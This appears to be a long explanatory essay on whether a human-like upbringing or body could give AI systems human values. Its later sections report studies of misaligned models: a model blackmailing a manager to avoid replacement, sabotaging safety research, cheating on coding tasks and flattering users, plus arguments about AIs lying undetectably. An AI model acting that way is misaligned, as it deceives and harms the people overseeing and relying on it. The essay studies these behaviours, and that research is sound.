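| Part of the upbringing | What an android adds | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people | Contact with faces, movement, voices and touch | Cameras, microphones and ordinary recognition software |
| Learning sympathy | A close view of people's daily lives | Video |
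| Wanting approval | A gaze that people can see and meet | Live conversation, or a character on a screen |
| Touch | Hugs, comforting and rough play | Simulation, with much less realism |
| Treatment as a person | A presence that invites people to act like parents or friends | A voice and a face on a screen, in part |
| Gaining years of experience quickly | Nothing, since it slows learning to real time | Fast simulation or video |

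Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors for faces, ways of walking, human voices and soft touch that help determine whom they care about. An AI would need something similar, or it might care about teddy bears instead of people. Of these signals, only touch clearly requires a body, and no single one is indispensable, since blind or paralysed children still come to care about people.

Shared attention is a better argument for an android. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, also by Byrnes, the approval reward is strongest when two people interact and pay attention to each other. If a robot's eyes and head turn, a parent can easily see what it is attending to, and so can tell whether it noticed the broken cup or the crying sister. A character on a screen can turn its eyes too, but it can't follow someone into the next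 room.

There is some evidence that having a body leads people to treat an AI like a child. In a study published in 2007, Fumihide Tanaka, Aaron Cicourel and Javier Movellan placed QRIO, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall, in a nursery for 45 sessions over five months. The toddlers gradually came to treat it more like another child than a toy. When it lay down with a flat battery, some covered it with a blanket and said "night-night". One simple change, making QRIO giggle when a child touched its head, was among the most effective.

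QRIO got much of the treatment that a child would get, but the toddlers' affection did little to shape its values because it had no instincts that could respond to being given a blanket. The study shows that a small humanoid can receive a kind of social upbringing, which is only half of what Jilk and his co-authors proposed.

The same body would also make the time problem much worse. A disembodied AI would have to slow down only for conversation, but an android can't pour a drink or walk to school a thousand times faster than a person, so 20 years of bodily experience would take 20 years. A thousand androids could collect that much between them in a week, but each would have known its family for only that week. They could learn about many different kitchens this way, but not what it is like to have to face someone three months after breaking a promise to them.

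A simulated body would avoid the delay, and the developers could give it touch sensors and even bodily needs. But the people around it would have to be simulated too, because real people would bring back the delay. A mixed childhood seems more practical, with most of the experience from video and simulation and a much smaller part from living people. An android might be useful for that part. It is hard to say whether it would be worth the cost, because nobody knows how much touch and physical company contribute to a human child's morality when the child can already see, hear and talk to people.

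### What a fair test would compare

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI could be raised like a child. Cog and the iCub didn't develop far enough, Sophia didn't learn that way, and no one knows how to build the instincts that the stronger proposal requires. If a company raised one android in one family and found it charming, that wouldn't show that the upbringing had worked, because the charm might come from the android's LLM.

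A fair test would start with identical learners and vary three things separately:

- **Instincts.** Some learners would have built-in rewards for sympathy and approval, and others would not.
- **Upbringing.** Some would live among people who cared for and corrected them, while others would get the same amount of experience from video, or from people who were merely polite.
- **Body.** Some would have an android body, some a simulated one, and some only text and speech.

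Combining two kinds of learner, three upbringings and three bodies gives 18 groups, and each would need several learners in case one turned out well by luck. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a loving family would make little difference to how much the learners without instincts care about people, while Jilk's proposal implies a large difference among those with instincts. If the video group did as well as the family group, that would support Byrnes's shortcut, and if the text-and-speech group did as well as the androids, the body would seem unnecessary.

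The researchers would have to measure more than good manners. They could check whether a learner helped a stranger when this meant giving up something it wanted and it had no reason to think anyone was watching. The people judging its behavior shouldn't know how it was raised. The researchers should also test it again after a long period away from its family, among people who rewarded selfishness, to find out whether the effects of its upbringing had lasted.

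Small parts of this are possible now. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire let robots of one design develop in three settings, one ordinary, one full of new experiences and one with very little stimulation, and the robots went through different stages of development. The study was about thinking, but the same method would work for studying kindness. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents would be an easy place to start. Researchers could program only half of the agents to give weight to their partner's hunger, let some from each half grow up with generous partners and the others with stingy ones, and then see which agents shared food with a stranger.

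## Whether acting human makes an AI safe

Nobody has raised a robot among people long enough to find out whether it would come to share their values. LLMs are the closest existing test of that part of the proposal, because they learn to act human without having a body. Their training text contains many examples of people comforting one another, apologising, and keeping or breaking promises, and the models learn to continue such text convincingly.

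Acting human can mean just behaving as a person would, though, or also having a person's motives, or keeping those motives when circumstances change. Suppose a woman does the shopping for a frail neighbour. She behaves like a kind person, but she has a kind person's motives only if she cares about him and isn't just hoping to inherit his house. Later he gives her control of his bank account. If she still spends his money only on his groceries, she has kept those motives in her new circumstances.

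A polite chatbot has shown only that it can behave like a kind person in conversation. The robot experiments by Alt and by Sun and colleagues suggest that this guarantees little about how it will act in other settings, since some models refused a dangerous request in text and then carried it out with a robot arm.

### Whether imitation installs a motive

An actor can imitate a drunk by studying how drunk people slur and sway, but he has to stay sober to do it well every night. Sceptics think that an LLM, similarly, needs an accurate model of kindness to predict what a kind person would write, but may not need to be kind. If something else determines its choices, it could stop acting kindly as soon as the role no longer suits the situation.

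Those who disagree reply that an actor has a life outside the theatre, while it is unclear whether an LLM has anything comparable. If a model does nearly all its work as one trained character, that character's habits determine whether it deletes files or sends a threatening email. Those actions do the same harm even if the model is only playing a role.

The sceptics are right that a model can convincingly imitate a motive without having it, but it may also have the motive. The comparison with an actor playing drunk is misleading in one respect, because rehearsal can't put alcohol in the actor's blood, while training does change the parameters that produce a model's choices. Researchers can use experiments to examine how far a trained trait spreads and what inside the model causes it.

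### Narrow training that changes a whole character

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that had security holes the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave people. It did this about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6% of the time on a wider set. The effect disappeared when they trained the model on the same code but had the users ask for insecure examples for a computer security class.

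Other traits spread in the same way. Some of the same researchers later trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When they asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Most of the broader misbehaviour went away when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

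*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation, in which an LLM learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Insecure code in the training data is then evidence about which character is writing. Someone who hides security holes from a customer is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on that code makes the model behave more like such a person. The same code written for a class doesn't suggest malice, because the person writing it is just being helpful.

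The bird names count against a less dramatic explanation of the classroom result, that the model learned to write bad code only when asked for it. So does evidence from inside the models. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening this pattern produced malicious answers, and weakening it reduced them. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to return a corrupted model to normal.

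These results support the view that a trained character can steer behaviour broadly. They also suggest that the character is easy to replace. A robot maker that fine-tunes an LLM on its own narrow data could change more of the model's behaviour than it intended, although nobody seems to have reported this happening in a robot.

### Antisocial and kind personas

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, needed even fewer examples. They took psychological questionnaires that measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others coldly), answered every item to get the highest possible score, and fine-tuned seven models on the answers. They also trained versions on the opposite answers, for 56 models in all. Then they tested the models on different questionnaires, moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie, all of which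 they had also given to 318 people.

The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items.

| Average result | Before training | After the Machiavellian items |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, from 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Understanding of others' feelings, from 1 to 5 | 3.62 | 3.63 |
| Freedom from pleasure in others' pain, from 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 2.39 |
| Harmful acts endorsed when they serve a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% |
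| Harmful acts endorsed when they don't | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| Selfish lies, out of three opportunities | 1.03 | 1.43 |

The models' scores for understanding feelings hardly changed, but their scores for caring about them fell sharply. Damasio and his colleagues fear this combination in machines that only recognise emotions. However, the scores come from questionnaires and hypothetical problems, so they don't show what the models would do in a long task. Testing that would be difficult, because fine-tuning had also left the models poor at following instructions and at giving longer answers.

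Lulla and colleagues say the results closely mirror human antisocial profiles, which is more convincing for some traits than for others. Their human measurements predicted psychopathy fairly well, but predicted narcissism worse than guessing the average. All the antisocial versions, including the narcissistic and psychopathic ones, also scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the training seems to have produced general nastiness more than three distinct personalities.

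Lulla's earlier remark that kind prompts left chatbots neutral needs some qualification. In the 2026 experiments, models trained on the opposite of the antisocial answers became less antisocial, with an average score of 1.89. The published baseline is 2.73, but that is also the score for Machiavellianism alone, and the three baseline scores average about 2.5. The two kinds of training had fairly similar effects on this measure, since antisocial training moved models about half of the way from 2.5 to the top of the scale and the opposite training moved them about two-fifths of the way to the bottom.

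The untrained models also scored 4.53 out of 5 for sharing other people's feelings, so kind prompts may have had little left to improve. It is still worrying that 36 questionnaire items could undo so much of that empathy.

### Emotion-like patterns in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the causes of human-like behaviour inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. To find the pattern for each emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate", they averaged the activity for that emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, a technique called steering.

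In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another AI was about to replace it and that the manager in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening "desperate" raised this to 72%, and strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero.

The researchers also gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. In one of the steered runs, the model took a shortcut, but its written reasoning seemed composed and showed no sign of desperation.

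These patterns act partly like motives, because changing them changes what the model chooses, whereas an actor who plays a desperate man doesn't normally act desperately offstage. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting internal state that belonged to the Assistant. The patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including the feelings of characters in a story, although the model can use earlier text to keep track of emotions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that emotion-like patterns cause behaviour, but much weaker evidence that Claude has stable motives. It provides no evidence about whether Claude feels anything.

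The blackmail rates also come from an early version of the model. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

Strengthening "loving" made the model warmer but less safe in one respect, because it became more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people, but the more loving version called the paintings a gift. Weakening "nervous" made the model blackmail more often, apparently because it had fewer moral reservations.

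Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in patterns such as desperation as an early warning. It also suggests choosing training text that shows people staying calm and kind under pressure, because the model seems to acquire most of these patterns while learning to predict text.

### Raising a model on first-person text

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, would change the training text much more radically. Developers usually give a model most of its knowledge first and train it to behave well afterwards. Aydin and colleagues think this leaves its values as a thin coating that a clever prompt or some further training can remove. They propose teaching values and knowledge together, with five changes to the text:

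- **One point of view.** A single "I" encounters everything. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the model would see a sentence in which the "I" says it is reading the book today.
- **Experience.** Facts come with a setting and a reaction. The "I" might read about a scientist who falsified data and reflect on how one lie led to others.
- **Relationships.** The "I" talks with teachers, friends and relatives instead of only observing other people's conversations.
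- **Order.** Simple definitions of honesty come first, then historical cases of corruption, then difficult dilemmas in medicine or law.
- **Early values.** The text reflects the chosen values from the very start of training.

This imitates a human upbringing through text alone, with no body or actual family. Since nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, an existing LLM would do it. Aydin and colleagues hope the new model would absorb the existing LLM's values more deeply than that LLM did. The new model could also absorb its faults, and might be harder to correct if the method worked as intended.

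One of their sample dialogues shows how much the details matter. A grandfather tells the "I", "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you." That is a reason to be kind to people who can return the favour. A very powerful AI might no longer need any favours, so it would be safer for the grandfather to say that other people's pain matters to them as much as one's own does.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole proposal, and the paper reports no experiment. There is evidence for the more modest claim that the values in early training text affect how a model behaves. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues labelled text as desirable or undesirable during a model's initial training, which reduced undesirable output by up to tenfold. In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch with extra documents about AI systems that behave well. The models' misalignment score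 fell from 45% to 9%, and some of the benefit remained after later training.

Neither experiment tested the effect of the first-person "I" or the order of the lessons. A direct test could train two small models on the same facts, one with ordinary text and one with the rewritten version, then count how many malicious examples it took to corrupt each. The ordinary model would also need text that taught the same values, or the comparison couldn't show whether the "I" mattered.

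### Whether a faithful copy of a kind person would be safe

If engineers copied a decent person's motives as well as their manner, the copy might still have far more power than any decent person has ever had. Byrnes considers this possibility in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), which is about a hypothetical brain-like AGI, not LLMs.

Claude's praise for the painter is a mild example of Byrnes's worry that an AI moved by sympathy alone would impose happiness on people, for instance by keeping everyone drugged. Pride in respecting people's choices could counteract this, but only if sympathy and pride are balanced, since sympathy has no effect if it is too weak and overrides everything else if it is too strong. Byrnes reasons there should be a workable range in between, but nobody knows where it is.

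Even a balanced AI might slowly reach the same outcome by shifting social norms until people accepted the drugs. Byrnes thinks an AI with enough foresight could notice this and object to its own plan. He regards the drift as a possible failure but not an inevitable one.

Honesty has a different weakness. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. In a debate he stages with himself, his pessimistic side argues that he imagines this only because he really could get caught. By that argument, a vastly more intelligent AI could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would stop it from lying.

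Byrnes's optimistic side replies that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind it, yet he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right, so he must be protecting his view of himself as honest. People can also care about how they would look to a fictional character, who can't catch them. Byrnes concludes that motives that can survive extreme inequality of power exist but are "not automatic".

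As part of the optimistic case, Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and, Byrnes thinks, remained fairly sane and humble. The example is debatable, because Lee's government held political opponents for years without trial. Lee also depended on ministers, voters and foreign investors, while an AI that ran its own factories might depend on nobody.

Training could easily make an AI seem honest without making it value honesty. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest first, because listeners react immediately to how it comes across. An AI that was merely afraid of being caught would wait to deceive people until it had a plan good enough to avoid detection. Byrnes would rather make the AI dislike confusion and delight in understanding, and hope that it comes to admire people who explain things truthfully and takes pride in being like them. He admits that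 this is convoluted and that he isn't sure how the process works in people.

### What an AI would count as its own kind

A kind AI also has to recognise whom to be kind to. Byrnes describes two errors, indifference to people who matter and concern for things that don't. Human concern starts with inborn triggers such as faces, gait and voices, then expands or shrinks with experience. Someone who has always ignored bees may begin to care about them after reading an essay or because their friends do. People can also stop empathising with someone because thinking about that person's suffering is unpleasant.

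An AI that relied on the same triggers might neglect people who don't show them. A worker buried under rubble has no visible face, and a hospital's scheduling program may represent a patient only as a row in a table.

Nobody has tested whether a human-like body would make an AI safer, so any answer is conjecture. An AI can probably recognise people without such a body, but having one might help if the AI cared most about whatever resembled itself. An android that joins a family at meals and that people treat as one of them might class itself with humans.

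An android might equally class itself with other androids, which would resemble it much more closely than humans do. Their faces and voices would trigger the same concern that human ones do. A rescue robot might then go back into a burning house for an android, as a human firefighter might.

An AI can also describe itself as human without having a body. Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*. This mistake suggests that text alone can lead a model to present itself as a person, but it isn't evidence that the model feels sympathy for humans. It is probably safer to train an AI to care about humans directly, whatever it believes it is.

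### Whether good human behaviour is a high enough standard

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle for a generally intelligent agent. A robot that works in a nursing home has to make its own plans, deal with surprises and go on learning, or it will keep asking for instructions and be useless. But these abilities also enable it to deceive and disobey.

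Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, therefore proposes a more modest goal, which he calls bounded alignment. An agent meets this goal if nearly everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable nearly all the time. He says people should expect no more of such agents than of "well-behaved humans and trained animals". To achieve this, he would give AI drives and ways of processing information closer to those of animals, so that people and machines could understand each other better. He would also teach it ethics in stages from the beginning, much as Aydin and colleagues would.

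The main objection is that this standard works for people only because of their situation. A well-behaved person may still lose their temper or take a bribe, but colleagues, police and courts limit the damage, just as an owner can put a dog that bites on a lead. People also lapse in different ways and at different times, whereas a million copies of one model might all make the same mistake at once.

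Minai's own account strengthens the objection, because an occasional lapse is much more serious in an agent that nobody can stop. He says that artificial agents could copy their minds easily and improve them quickly, that kill switches would be futile, and that people may be no more able to constrain far more intelligent agents than chimpanzees are to constrain people.

Minai could reply that a low standard may still be the highest one available. If so, developers shouldn't build systems whose safety requires a higher one. He sees only two options, living with the risk or hoping that AGI never arrives, but people already handle imperfect humans in a third way, by limiting what any one of them controls. Two officers have to turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile, however well each has behaved. Two copies of the same model wouldn't provide that protection, because whatever led one to turn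 its key would probably lead the other to do the same.
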